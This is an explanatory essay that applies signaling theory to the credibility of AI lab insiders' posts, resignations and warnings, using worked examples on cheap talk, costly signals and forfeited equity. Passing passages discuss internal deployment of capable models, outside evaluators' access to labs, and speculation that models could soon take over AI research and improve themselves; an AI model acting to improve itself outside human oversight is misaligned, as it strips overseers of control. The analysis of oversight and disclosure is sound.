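# Costly signals and cheap talk in what AI lab insiders say

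## Why is it hard to judge what AI lab insiders say?

Signaling theory, a part of economics and game theory, studies situations where one person knows something another doesn't and may have reasons to mislead them. Its main result is that words persuade poorly when a liar could say the same thing, so an act that a liar would lose too much by doing deserves more trust. Economists use the theory to explain why job applicants get degrees, and biologists use it to explain why peacocks grow heavy tails.

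Insiders are current or former employees, executives and directors of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They have seen models, test results and internal arguments that the public has not. Some discuss what they have seen, usually on the social network X, and readers have to decide how much to believe without being able to check.

Two statements from 2026 show the range of what insiders say. While GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's newest model, Atty Eleti of the company's voice team wrote that he was "so excited for what comes next" and asked users what they would want from a new "omni" model, one that handles text, images, audio and video together. A colleague replied that such a model "sounds like a great idea". The Decoder's *OpenAI employees hint at a new omni model* described the exchange as a sign that OpenAI was building one. On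 September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that those who develop AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. His post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He had been at the company for four months, and his shares would have started to vest two months later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

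Most readers will give Coxon's words more weight than Eleti's, though neither man offered anything that an outsider could verify that day. Eleti may well have been excited, but an employee who felt nothing could have typed the same sentence without giving anything up, and the company would hardly have minded. Coxon's post came with the loss of a job and shares, which he would have had less reason to accept if he did not believe his warning. This is only a presumption, because people leave jobs for several reasons at once, and Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, where he worked before.

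### What outsiders cannot see

The companies hold the facts that would settle either statement. A lab can use a new model internally well before releasing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) describes labs that increasingly rely on highly capable models for engineering and AI research. It proposes that developers disclose facts outsiders mostly have to guess, including how internal models differ from public ones, how long they work without a person steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and who has access.

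The law does little to close this gap. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, requires the largest AI developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and submit quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they have used a model and expect to use it. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information about internal use a developer must disclose or make public. They grant that companies have some legitimate reasons to withhold details of their internal workflows, which would help competitors and could help attackers get around safeguards.

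Information about a lab's internal work usually becomes public because the company discloses it or someone leaks it. Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development" and reported an average fourfold rise in staff productivity with the preview version. Outsiders cannot repeat that measurement. At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman told employees in an internal memo that the company had finished pretraining (the first, large-scale stage of training) a model codenamed "Spud" and expected to have a "very strong model" within weeks. The public learned of this because the news site The Information obtained the memo, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. During those weeks, readers could not tell whether an OpenAI employee's cheerful post reflected this inside knowledge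 or ordinary enthusiasm.

A few outside specialists see more of what happens inside the labs, but they may not repeat everything they learn. Anthropic has agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like access" to its offices and internal tools, though Anthropic's employees are not to share certain categories of information, including model designs. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, and METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, describes both arrangements.

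Outsiders look for clues in what lab staff say. In January 2025, teasers from OpenAI staff led some enthusiasts to conclude that the company had secretly achieved artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task that a person can. Sam Altman had to tell them to cut their expectations by "100x", as Nolan (2025) recounts in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*. In August 2026, an employee's post about Codex, the company's coding agent, set off guesses about the release date of OpenAI's Astra model, and some people resorted to numerology, according to Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026).

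### What an insider has at stake

An employee who speaks out of turn risks losing their salary and, often, a larger amount of equity. AI labs pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, meaning shares or share-like units in the company, and for many employees it makes up most of what they own. Promised equity becomes the employee's own gradually, on a vesting schedule, and those who leave before the first vesting date usually get none of it. At Anthropic that date falls after six months, by Coxon's account. The amount an employee gives up by quitting therefore depends heavily on timing, since someone who resigns a week after the first vesting date keeps the first portion, while someone who resigns a week before it leaves with no shares. Axios noted that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had done so after years of work and presumably with vested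 stock.

Vested shares in a private company are still hard to sell because there is no open market for them. An employee may be able to sell some in a tender offer, in which the company lets eligible holders sell to buyers at a set price. Otherwise the employee has to wait for the initial public offering (IPO), when the company first lists its shares on a stock exchange, and then for the end of the lockup, a period after the listing when insiders may not sell. Until then, the employee's wealth rises and falls with what other people think of the company.

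Outsiders cannot tell whether Andrew Ho's warning about the AI labs cost him money overall. Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, and the next morning he advised his former colleagues on X to sell what they could, because he thought the leading labs were overvalued. He told Roytburg (2026), in *'I'm just stuck'*, that he held about $700,000 in shares, a "huge proportion" of his net worth, which he could not sell until after the IPO and lockup. He thought it plausible that the valuation could fall by half, which would cost him about $350,000 on paper, and persuading others to agree with him could only reduce the value of his shares. But Ho had also just founded a company to sell the labs training data for messy tasks that call for judgment. He argued that the labs were in trouble partly because their next gains would have to come from exactly those tasks, so his warning could also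 help his new business.

Contracts can also penalize insiders for speaking openly. A confidentiality agreement forbids revealing the company's non-public information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticizing the company, even on the basis of public facts. The exit agreement OpenAI used until 2024 included both. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, wrote that it barred former employees from criticizing the company for life and that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then violated the agreement, could lose vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, declined to sign.

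Companies also enforce secrecy on current employees. OpenAI confirmed in October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Its security team had asked them to unlock their personal phones and had found that some of them used disappearing messages in chats with an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers replied that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and Korbak said that "talking to METR" was his job, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The difference may matter little to a colleague thinking about speaking up, because in both accounts three people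 lost their jobs after a conversation with an outsider.

Insiders can also damage their reputations, a loss that is harder to put a figure on. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a researcher who leaves one will often want to work at another, or sell to it, as Ho does. OpenAI announced that it had dismissed the three for a "breach of trust", and any future employer can read that.

Almost all of these costs fall on the insider with bad news. A hint that something wonderful is coming reveals no detail a lawyer would object to, and if it affects the price of the speaker's shares at all, it raises it. According to TechSpot's summary, Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, sees the company as secretive yet preoccupied with X. It could be both if the hints that get out are ones it doesn't mind.

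### Costly signals and cheap talk

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, the listener cannot check it, and it binds nobody. For example, when a landlord tells a prospective tenant that a flat is quiet, the tenant cannot test the claim on an afternoon visit, and nothing happens to the landlord if it is untrue. Cheap talk can be honest, but it gives the listener little help in telling an honest speaker from a dishonest one.

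Suppose instead that the landlord adds a clause to the lease that lets the tenant leave within three months and get all the rent back. A landlord who knows about the nightclub downstairs would lose money on that clause and would probably refuse it, while one who believes the flat is quiet expects never to pay. The clause is a costly signal, an act or statement that is believable because it would cost too much for someone who did not mean it. The formal models of signaling depend on this kind of difference in cost.

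Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies similar ideas to AI companies and judges a signal by how easily someone could send it without doing the thing it stands for. By that test, a company's declaration that it intends to behave ethically is evidence only if companies that make such declarations behave better. An employee's declaration of excitement or alarm has the same weakness. Eleti's post is close to cheap talk. An employee whose hints keep coming to nothing will lose readers, but that penalty is small and slow. Coxon's resignation is a costlier signal, closer to the landlord's clause.

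### Sincere, accurate, checkable

Whether an insider believes a statement, whether it is true, and whether it contains anything someone else could check are three separate questions. It is easy to mix them up and conclude that a statement is probably true because the speaker gave up a lot to make it.

A costly signal is direct evidence only of the speaker's sincerity. A landlord who lives abroad and has never spent a night in the flat will readily sign the refund clause. The clause shows that the landlord believes the flat is quiet, but the tenant still cannot sleep. An insider can also be sincere and wrong, especially about the future, where having seen the inside of a lab helps only so far. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that AI would begin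 runaway self-improvement within months. The story is secondhand and the engineer is unnamed, so it proves little. If it is right, though, the engineer was quite possibly sincere but certainly mistaken about the date.

Whether outsiders can check a statement depends much more on what it says than on who says it. When Altman denied the rumors of January 2025, he wrote that "we are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it". Anyone could check the first claim by waiting a month, but outsiders could no more check the second than the rumor it answered. On September 28, 2026, the day before OpenAI's developer conference, he posted "We have found a new thing", which Financiarul.ro's *OpenAI promite peste 20 de lansări la DevDay 2026* (2026) reproduced. This was a vaguepost, a short public hint that something important has happened, with no checkable detail, so almost anything OpenAI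 showed on stage would have made it true.

A warning can be just as hard to check, even when the person giving it made a sacrifice to do so. Coxon wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic "is acting responsibly", but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His charge was a judgment about where the race leads, with no particular event for a reporter or regulator to look up.

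Insiders' warnings sometimes lack detail because of confidentiality agreements. In 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that such agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that they offered few specifics. The agreements may explain why, since they cover the non-public facts an outsider would need to check a warning. An insider who wants to stay within the rules has to leave those facts out. Balesni lost his job even though, according to the letter that the three fired researchers posted, he had been careful "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them".

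## When does paying a price make a statement believable?

When an insider leaves out the facts that outsiders could check, readers have little to judge the warning by except what the insider gave up to make it. Economists have worked out when such a sacrifice should persuade anyone, starting with hiring. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer who cannot see an applicant's ability might still infer it from something the applicant chooses to do.

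### Spence's job market

Spence imagined two kinds of worker, one producing 1 unit of value for the employer and the other producing 2. The employer finds out which is which only after hiring them. Applicants can get as much education as they like before they apply. In the example, education doesn't make workers more productive, but it has a cost, which includes time and mental strain as well as money. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2.

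Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* of education is a more productive worker, and pays those applicants 2 and everyone else 1. Education below y* doesn't raise the wage, and education beyond y* doesn't raise it further, so each applicant gets either none or exactly y*. Less productive workers end up with 1 if they don't study and 2 − y* if they do, so they don't study if y* is greater than 1. More productive workers end up with 1 if they don't study and 2 − y*/2 if they do, so they study if y* is less than 2. If y* is 1.5, for instance, studying would leave a less productive worker with 0.5 instead of 1, and a more productive worker with 1.25 instead of 1. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups completely. Each round of hiring then confirms the employer's belief, and nobody has a reason to act differently.

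Within that range, a bar of 1.9 sorts the applicants exactly as well as one of 1.1 but leaves the more productive workers with less. When half the applicants are of each kind, everyone would be better off if nobody used education as a signal and the employer paid them all the average, 1.5.

An education requirement can also fail to separate workers. If the employer expects every applicant to have a modest amount of education and pays those without it only 1, they will all get it, and the employer will learn nothing from it. Spence noted that job requirements with no function could persist in this way. Separating workers also depends on which levels of education are available. If education came only in amounts of 1 or 3 units, 1 unit would not tell the two kinds of worker apart, and the higher wage would not make 3 units worthwhile even for the more productive workers.

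### Putting a price on a warning

The same reasoning works for insiders. Suppose that an insider who believes the danger is real would give up as much as $3m to be heard. Suppose that another, who doesn't believe in the danger but would enjoy the attention, or wants to hurt a former boss or promote a new company, would give up at most $0.5m. Speaking costs both of them the same. These sums are invented, and only their order matters.

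| Cost of speaking | Sincere insider's net gain | Insincere insider's net gain | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2m | $2.8m | −$0.2m + $0.5m = $0.3m | Both |
| $1m | $2m | −$0.5m | Only the sincere insider |
| $4m | −$1m | −$3.5m | Neither |

Any cost between $0.5m and $3m meets the separating condition, meaning that it is low enough for a sincere speaker to pay and too high for an insincere one. In Spence's example the reward was the same for everyone and the cost differed, whereas here the cost is the same and the reward differs. Either difference can separate sincere speakers from insincere ones. *Communication and Common Interest*, a study of how honest communication can evolve, lists both extra expense for liars and extra benefit for the honest as routes to it.

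The payment shows only how much the speaker wants to be heard. Game Theory 101, a teaching site, uses similar reasoning to explain sanctions, which hurt the country that imposes them, so a government that cares little about an issue will not bother. An insider with a bitter enough grudge might also value being heard at $3m, and a cost of $1m would not stop that person. The argument therefore assumes that people who believe in the danger usually want to be heard more than people with other motives do, which seems likely in most cases.

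In the table, if speaking costs $1m, an insider who keeps quiet probably doesn't believe in the danger. If it costs $4m, everyone keeps quiet, so outsiders learn nothing from silence. OpenAI's exit agreement before 2024, which put vested equity at risk, may have raised the cost that far for some former employees, in which case their silence was poor evidence that they had no worries. An insider's options may also be too coarse, like Spence's blocks of education. Someone who can only post for free or resign and lose $4m has no option whose cost falls in the useful range.

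Spence's employer finds out after hiring how productive each worker is, but readers of a warning seldom find out whether the insider meant it. The public could therefore go on trusting the wrong kind of sacrifice for years. Readers also can't rely much on reputation, because a person who resigns in protest typically does it once. Spence addressed the same problem when he wrote that signaling costs take the place of reputation for people who, like job seekers, enter the market too rarely to build one.

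### How far should a price move a reader?

Real insiders will sort themselves less neatly than the table suggests, because some sincere ones have children and a mortgage and some insincere ones are reckless. Spence expected random variation in costs to stop employers from telling workers apart perfectly. When costs vary this way, paying a price changes the odds that a speaker is sincere but doesn't prove it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change.

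Suppose that 30 of 100 insiders who might issue a warning would mean it. If speaking requires no sacrifice and all 100 speak, a reader who hears one of them has a 30% chance of hearing a sincere person, the same chance the reader would have guessed beforehand. The chance is still 30% if only half of each group speaks.

If 40% of the sincere insiders and 4% of the insincere ones still speak once speaking has a cost, there are 12 sincere speakers and, on average, 2.8 insincere ones. The chance that a speaker is sincere is then 12 out of 14.8, or 81%.

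Multiplying odds is a quicker way to get the same result. Before anyone speaks, the odds of sincerity are 30 to 70, or 0.43. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a sincere speaker is to make the statement than an insincere one, is 40 divided by 4, or 10. Multiplying the two gives odds of 4.3 to 1, or 81%.

For a given starting figure, only the ratio of the two rates matters. If the cost were so high that 4% of the sincere and 0.4% of the insincere spoke, the answer would still be 81%, although readers would hear from one or two people instead of about fifteen. The starting figure also matters a great deal, so two reasonable people can watch the same resignation and disagree about whether the person meant it. A reader who thinks that only 5% of potential speakers are sincere should move to about 34% after the same warning at the same cost, while one who starts at 60% should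 move to 94%.

Silence changes a reader's estimate of an insider's sincerity much less than speech does. About 85 insiders in this example stay quiet, and 18 of them are sincere, so a reader who learns that an insider had the chance to speak and didn't should lower the estimate from 30% to 21%. All these percentages concern sincerity only.

### Does an honest signal have to hurt?

A warning is not necessarily more believable the more it hurts the person who gives it. For decades, many biologists believed that a similar rule held for animals. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that ornaments such as the peacock's tail are handicaps, which lower a male's chance of survival and so demonstrate his quality to females. He later generalized this into the handicap principle, that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". The idea was controversial until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical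 model in which each increase in display harms low-quality males more than high-quality males. Grafen concluded that the model vindicated Zahavi, and most of the field agreed.

Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that the field misread Grafen's model. Signals in the model are honest because the same display costs a weak male more than a strong one. Each male displays as much as is worthwhile for him, and none wastes anything to prove his strength. They add that the cost honest animals actually bear is neither sufficient nor necessary to keep signals honest.

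*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) describes a hypothetical animal that can advertise any quality up to its true one for free but dies if it advertises more. Every such animal advertises its true quality, at no cost. Somebody who measured only the costs the animals incurred would find none and might conclude that their signals were worthless. The landlord's refund clause works in the same way. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that honest signalling can be stable whatever the signal costs honest signallers, even if sending it is itself a benefit to them.

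In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) tested the two views on 196 students in Budapest. In each round a computer made half the students senders and gave each sender a high or low quality that nobody else could see. The sender chose one of two symbols, and a receiver who saw only the symbol decided whether to hand over a prize. Every sender wanted the prize, worth 1,200 Hungarian forints (a few dollars). Receivers won the same amount only if they gave the prize to a high-quality sender or refused it to a low-quality one.

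The researchers varied the price of the stronger symbol for high-quality senders, who paid 100 forints, paid nothing or received 100 for using it. They also varied how much more it cost than the weaker symbol. In some games it cost no more, in others it cost everyone 1,500 more, and in the rest it cost low-quality senders 1,500 more but high-quality senders only 200 more.

The price that high-quality senders paid made no clear difference to honesty. Senders chose the symbol that matched their quality 60% of the time when honesty cost money, 57% when it was free and 59% when it earned money. The difference in cost between the symbols mattered much more. Senders were honest 49% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, when both symbols cost the same, and 71% of the time when the extra cost of the stronger symbol was much higher for low-quality senders. By the last rounds of those games,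 about 65% of high-quality senders and fewer than 10% of low-quality ones chose the stronger symbol.

That is a likelihood ratio of at least 6.5, which would raise a starting figure of 30% to about 74%. It is encouraging that real people produced something close to the invented 40% and 4%, but these were students who played for small sums and learned the result after every round, whereas an insider decides once, with a career at stake. About a third of the high-quality senders still didn't use the stronger symbol, though it was available, and some sincere insiders will probably also keep quiet without a good reason.

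Signals in nature are often costly. Lachmann and colleagues expect them to be cheap when the two sides want the same thing or the receiver can verify the claim, and costly otherwise. A male sparrow's black bib, for example, is a very cheap signal of how well he fights. Rivals can test it by starting a fight, and other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate, though biologists have argued about how well the sparrow evidence holds up. A peahen can't test a male's genetic quality this way, because it becomes apparent only later, in his offspring.

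An insider who says a company skipped a required safety test on a particular date is in the sparrow's position, because a regulator can ask for the records and a liar could end up in court. Such a statement can be credible even if the insider gives up nothing by making it. An insider who says AI will probably cause a catastrophe within ten years is in the peacock's position. Nobody can check the forecast in time to act on it, so readers have to ask what someone who didn't believe it would have lost by saying it. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives the same rule for governments that try to convince each other of their intentions. A signal is credible only if it would be costly for a dishonest sender, though an honest sender may lose nothing by sending it.

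### Burned money

Some costs are the same for honest and dishonest people. In the simplest case, which game theorists call "burned money", a speaker publicly destroys a sum of money. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) models a speaker who can both send free messages and burn money. *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) corrects an error in that paper's main theorem and confirms that burning money can be enough to make speakers reveal everything they know.

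A cost that is the same for everyone can still help the public tell insiders apart, as a simple case of the model shows. Suppose an insider privately rates the danger of a new system between 0 and 1. If the public knew the rating, it would respond with that much caution, but the insider always wants 0.1 more. His loss is the square of the gap between the response he wants and the response he gets. If words are free, an insider whose true rating is 0.5 would like to claim 0.6, and the public knows this and discounts whatever he says.

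Now suppose that the public believes a rating only if the insider burns 0.2 times that rating, in the same units as his loss. If he claims 0.5, his real opinion, he burns 0.10 and loses another 0.01 because the response is weaker than he would like, for a total of 0.11. If he claims 0.6, he gets exactly the response he wants but has to burn 0.12. Exaggerating therefore leaves him slightly worse off, and so does understating. He burns the amount that matches his real opinion, and the public can infer his opinion from it.

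Burning money makes a statement believable because an insider who sees more danger values a stronger response more, so he is willing to burn more to get it. The $3m and $0.5m insiders differed in the same way.

Kartik also proved that if the speaker has only a little money to burn, the outcome is close to what talk alone would produce. A new employee with few shares may therefore not have enough to lose to be convincing in this way.

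Suppose two former employees each give up $1m, and one predicts disaster in three years while the other predicts it in ten. Kartik's model also implies that, except in borderline cases, listeners can learn something from the difference between their predictions only if free statements could have been informative without anyone burning money. The $1m makes both people more believable as worried insiders, but it doesn't make either date more reliable.

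### What forfeited equity costs different people

Forfeited shares look a lot like burned money, because the person who leaves loses them even though the company keeps them. Unlike burned money, which costs everyone the same, a block of shares is worth different amounts to different people.

An employee might have to forfeit shares with a stated value of $2m that nobody can sell before 2030. If he thinks there is an even chance that a catastrophe will make money useless before then, he should value them at about $1m. A colleague who sees no danger values them at the full $2m. As in Spence's example, the cost is y for one person and y/2 for the other. The sincere insider who would pay $3m to be heard will now give up shares with a stated value of up to $6m, while the insincere one still stops at $0.5m, so the range of prices that separates them roughly doubles.

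So a sincere insider who forfeits shares gives up less, by his own estimate, than the headline figure. The gesture is just as convincing, despite what critics sometimes say, because someone who was pretending would lose the full amount. The exception is an insider who wants the money to prevent the catastrophe, for example by funding safety research, and who may value it more than anyone.

Employees who think the company's shares are overvalued also lose less, by their own estimate, when they give them up, even if they see no danger. An employee who would pay $0.5m for attention will give up shares with a stated value of $1m if they think the shares are worth half that, or $5m if they think they are worth a tenth. The second figure is more than the sincere insider would have given up before discounting for catastrophe. Some insiders do doubt the stated value, as Andrew Ho did when he left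 OpenAI. He was open about this, but an employee who shared his opinion and presented their departure as a matter of conscience would look the same from outside as one who feared for the world.

Yoder describes a similar problem between governments. When one government makes a friendly gesture, the other often can't tell which issue prompted it, and a government with hostile aims has a reason to encourage the flattering interpretation. An employee who gives up equity after losing faith in the stock has the same incentive. Forfeited salary is easier to interpret, because a dollar of cash is worth a dollar even to someone who thinks the shares are overpriced.

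Outsiders also need to separate the cost of leaving from the cost of speaking. An employee who has already decided to go, for a new job or because of exhaustion, will lose his unvested shares whether or not he issues a warning, so the warning may cost him nothing extra. He is like the students in Budapest whose two symbols cost the same, and whose choices were no guide to their quality. The full loss counts as the price of the warning only if he would otherwise have stayed. Usually the only evidence of that is his own claim, which he can make at no cost.

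The comparison also depends on wealth. Economists often assume that losing the same fraction of one's wealth hurts equally at any level. On that assumption, an engineer with $1.2m who gives up $1m suffers as much as an executive with $60m who gives up $50m. Losing $1m would hurt the executive only as much as losing $20,000 would hurt the engineer. A price that would deter nearly any insincere engineer might not deter an insincere executive who wanted to be heard, and it would also keep many sincere engineers quiet. A reader who knows only that someone gave up $1m therefore can't tell how strong the signal was. Jacob Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI when he gave up his Anthropic shares, and the more that equity is worth, the less readers can infer from what he lost.

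## What can upbeat hints from current employees tell an outsider?

Readers could weigh what Jacob Coxon gave up, but a current employee who posts that something exciting is coming gives up nothing. The post can still be informative. People usually believe a stranger who says the next train isn't running, because the stranger gains nothing by misleading them. Statements that require no sacrifice can convey less the more the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

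### How much can free words carry?

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something a receiver doesn't. The sender sends a free message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

Suppose the sender is a lab employee who knows how big a step an unreleased model is, on a scale from 0 (users will hardly notice) to 1 (it will change the world), with every value equally likely. Readers want their excitement to match the truth, while the employee wants it to exceed the truth by a fixed amount, b, which measures the conflict of interest. As in the burned-money example, each side's loss is the square of the gap between the excitement it wants and the excitement that results.

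If b is 0.1, as in that example, the employee can't simply report the number, because readers would learn to subtract 0.1 from whatever he said. He would then add 0.2, and precise numbers would soon mean nothing.

Two rough messages can still be credible, however. Suppose the employee says "low" when the truth is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. Readers' excitement will then be 0.15 if they hear "low" and 0.65 if they hear "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. An employee who knows that the truth is exactly 0.3 would like their excitement to be 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. If the truth is lower he prefers the response to "low", and if it is higher he prefers the response to "high", so he never gains by using the wrong word, even though there is no penalty for doing so.

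The boundary must be at 0.3. An employee at the boundary is indifferent between the two messages only if the excitement he wants is halfway between the two responses, which requires the upper range to be wider than the lower one by 4b, here 0.4. A third message would require ranges of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 1.2, more than the scale's length of 1. In general, the number of messages that readers can tell apart is the largest N for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1.

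| Conflict of interest (b) | Most messages that work | Truth behind the most upbeat one | Readers' best guess on hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the employee's words have no connection with what he knows, so readers keep the guess they started with. Economists call this babbling. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that babbling is possible at every level of b. If readers ignore all hints, employees have no reason to choose their words with care, and readers are then right to ignore them. The table therefore gives the most that cheap talk could convey.

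The wording of a hint doesn't affect how much it tells an outsider. In *Cheap Talk*, lecture notes from Columbia, Dean (2017) remarks that the sender could use the names of football teams as messages. By the same logic, an emoji would tell an outsider as much as a paragraph, provided the employee posts it only when the news is big.

### Why "low" says more than "high"

Before hearing anything, readers guess 0.5. When b is 0.1, "high" raises the guess by 0.15 and "low" cuts it by 0.35. When b is 0.2, "high" raises it by only 0.05 and "low" cuts it by 0.45, because the employee says "high" nine times out of ten and readers learn little from hearing it. A speaker who gains from good news therefore conveys little by announcing it and much more by playing it down. Wolitzky compares this to a confession, in which someone who wants to look as impressive as possible is believable when admitting to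 being at the bottom.

Few employees will post that the next model is a disappointment, so in practice outsiders have to treat silence as the unfavorable signal. Alarming posts from current employees are harder to interpret, because alarm about a product can also advertise its power.

An employee gains nothing by exaggerating if readers understand that he does it. On average, such readers end up exactly as excited as the truth warrants, whatever the employee's bias. The bias only makes the message less precise. At b = 0.1 the two words remove about 63% of the readers' average squared error, and at b = 0.2 they remove about 27%. This loss of precision hurts the employee too, because he also wants excitement to be higher when the news is better.

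The rule about "low" and "high" assumes that the employee already knows the truth. *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei, 2015) models a speaker who must first spend resources to get information, and finds that one who is biased upward can be more precise when recommending a larger response. An employee who spent months testing a model before praising it might be such a speaker. But most hints probably come from people who learned what they know through their ordinary work.

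Some employees may want readers to be as excited as possible, whatever the truth. Readers can learn nothing from how strongly these employees praise a model, but may still be able to believe their comparisons between two things. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so he has no reason to lie about which is better. Knowing this, the buyer makes a purchase two times in three, up from one in two without the advice. In the same way, a remark that a new model has improved more at coding than at writing deserves more trust than a remark that the model is amazing. Wolitzky cautions that even a slight preference for selling one of the goods could determine what the seller says. Atty Eleti might have such a preference, since he works on voice at OpenAI and the "omni" model he asked users about would handle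 audio.

### What lying costs add

Crawford and Sobel assumed that lying costs the speaker nothing. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a cost to their model. The speaker may face an audit and a penalty, have to work to fake the evidence, or simply dislike lying. In Kartik's main example, the cost rises with the square of the exaggeration, so doubling an exaggeration quadruples the cost.

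In the outcome Kartik concentrates on, nearly everyone exaggerates and readers are not fooled. Suppose b = 0.25, at which claims convey nothing if exaggerating carries no penalty, and suppose that exaggerating by some amount hurts the employee as much as a response that misses his wishes by that amount. Kartik's formulas then imply that an employee who knows the truth is 0.2 claims about 0.4, and one who knows it is 0.5 claims about 0.74. Readers expect the exaggeration and correctly infer 0.2 and 0.5. An employee who knew the truth was 0.5 and said so would do worse, because readers would infer about 0.28. Employees who know the truth is above roughly 0.66 all claim the maximum, so readers can't tell them apart.

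A cost of lying therefore recovers much of the information that cheap talk loses, but none at the top of the scale, where talk of superintelligence belongs.

Kartik's real-world example is a brokerage analyst whose firm also helps a company sell its shares. The firm's business gives the analyst a reason to recommend the stock, while pay and reputation for accurate recommendations discourage exaggeration. The more those rewards matter to the analyst, the less inflated the recommendations should be. Employees at AI labs have a similar reason to be upbeat because they hold shares in their companies, but hardly anyone pays them for accurate posts.

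### How a vaguepost avoids the cost

The word "vaguepost" resembles the older "vaguebooking", which meant hinting at private drama on Facebook so that friends would ask about it. AI enthusiasts on X mostly use "vaguepost" for teasers from lab employees, though critics have also applied it to alarming posts, including Coxon's.

Kartik's model helps explain why the habit carries so little risk. He extended it to statements that place the truth somewhere in a range, and suggested that such a statement is a lie only to the extent that its most favorable reading is false. Someone who says that the truth lies between 0.3 and 1 hasn't lied at all if it turns out to be 0.3. A post such as "big things coming" covers almost the whole scale, so nearly any release will make it true. If no release follows, nobody can show that the post was a lie, because it gave no date, so a penalty for lying can't deter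 it.

Readers can protect themselves by treating a range as though the speaker had named the bottom of it. In the model, an employee with better news could say so precisely just as easily, so vagueness is a bad sign. Under this rule, "big things coming" means the smallest thing that would justify the words, perhaps a product update, and posting such hints would achieve nothing if everybody read them this way.

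Not everyone discounts upbeat hints from employees. Kartik et al. (2007) cite laboratory experiments in which people differed in how shrewdly they responded to the same message. A vaguepost on X reaches both shrewd and credulous readers, and the credulous are more likely to repeat it. Because the employee only hints and these readers infer the exaggerated claim themselves, nobody at the company has to retract it.

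### OpenAI, December 2024 to January 2025

Within days of OpenAI releasing the full version of its reasoning model o1 in December 2024, Vahid Kazemi, a member of the company's technical staff, wrote on X that in his opinion "we have already achieved AGI and it's even more clear with O1". Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"* reports that he meant the models were "better than most humans at most tasks", not that they beat every human at every task.

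Al-Sibai called this an unconventional and convenient definition of AGI. Kazemi's post was more than a vaguepost, because he made a claim and explained what it meant. The claim was still hard to disprove, since he had chosen the definition himself and there is no agreed list of "most tasks" to check it against.

In January another OpenAI researcher, Stephen McAleer, wrote that he "kinda" missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence". Read literally, this means that OpenAI now knew how to build something far more capable than people. It may also have been a joke, and readers couldn't tell from the post. The same month Altman claimed on his blog that OpenAI had worked out how to build AGI in the usual sense of the term.

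Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI with no access to the company's secrets, then tried to explain why OpenAI's staff seemed "weirdly, almost euphorically, optimistic". According to Nolan, he suggested that they had watched their models improve steadily from GPT-4o to o3, a newer reasoning model. He also speculated that the company might have reached the point where its models could soon take over AI research and improve themselves. OpenAI had announced in December that it was testing o3, so the progress behind the first explanation was already public, but outsiders had only the mood of some posts as evidence for the second.

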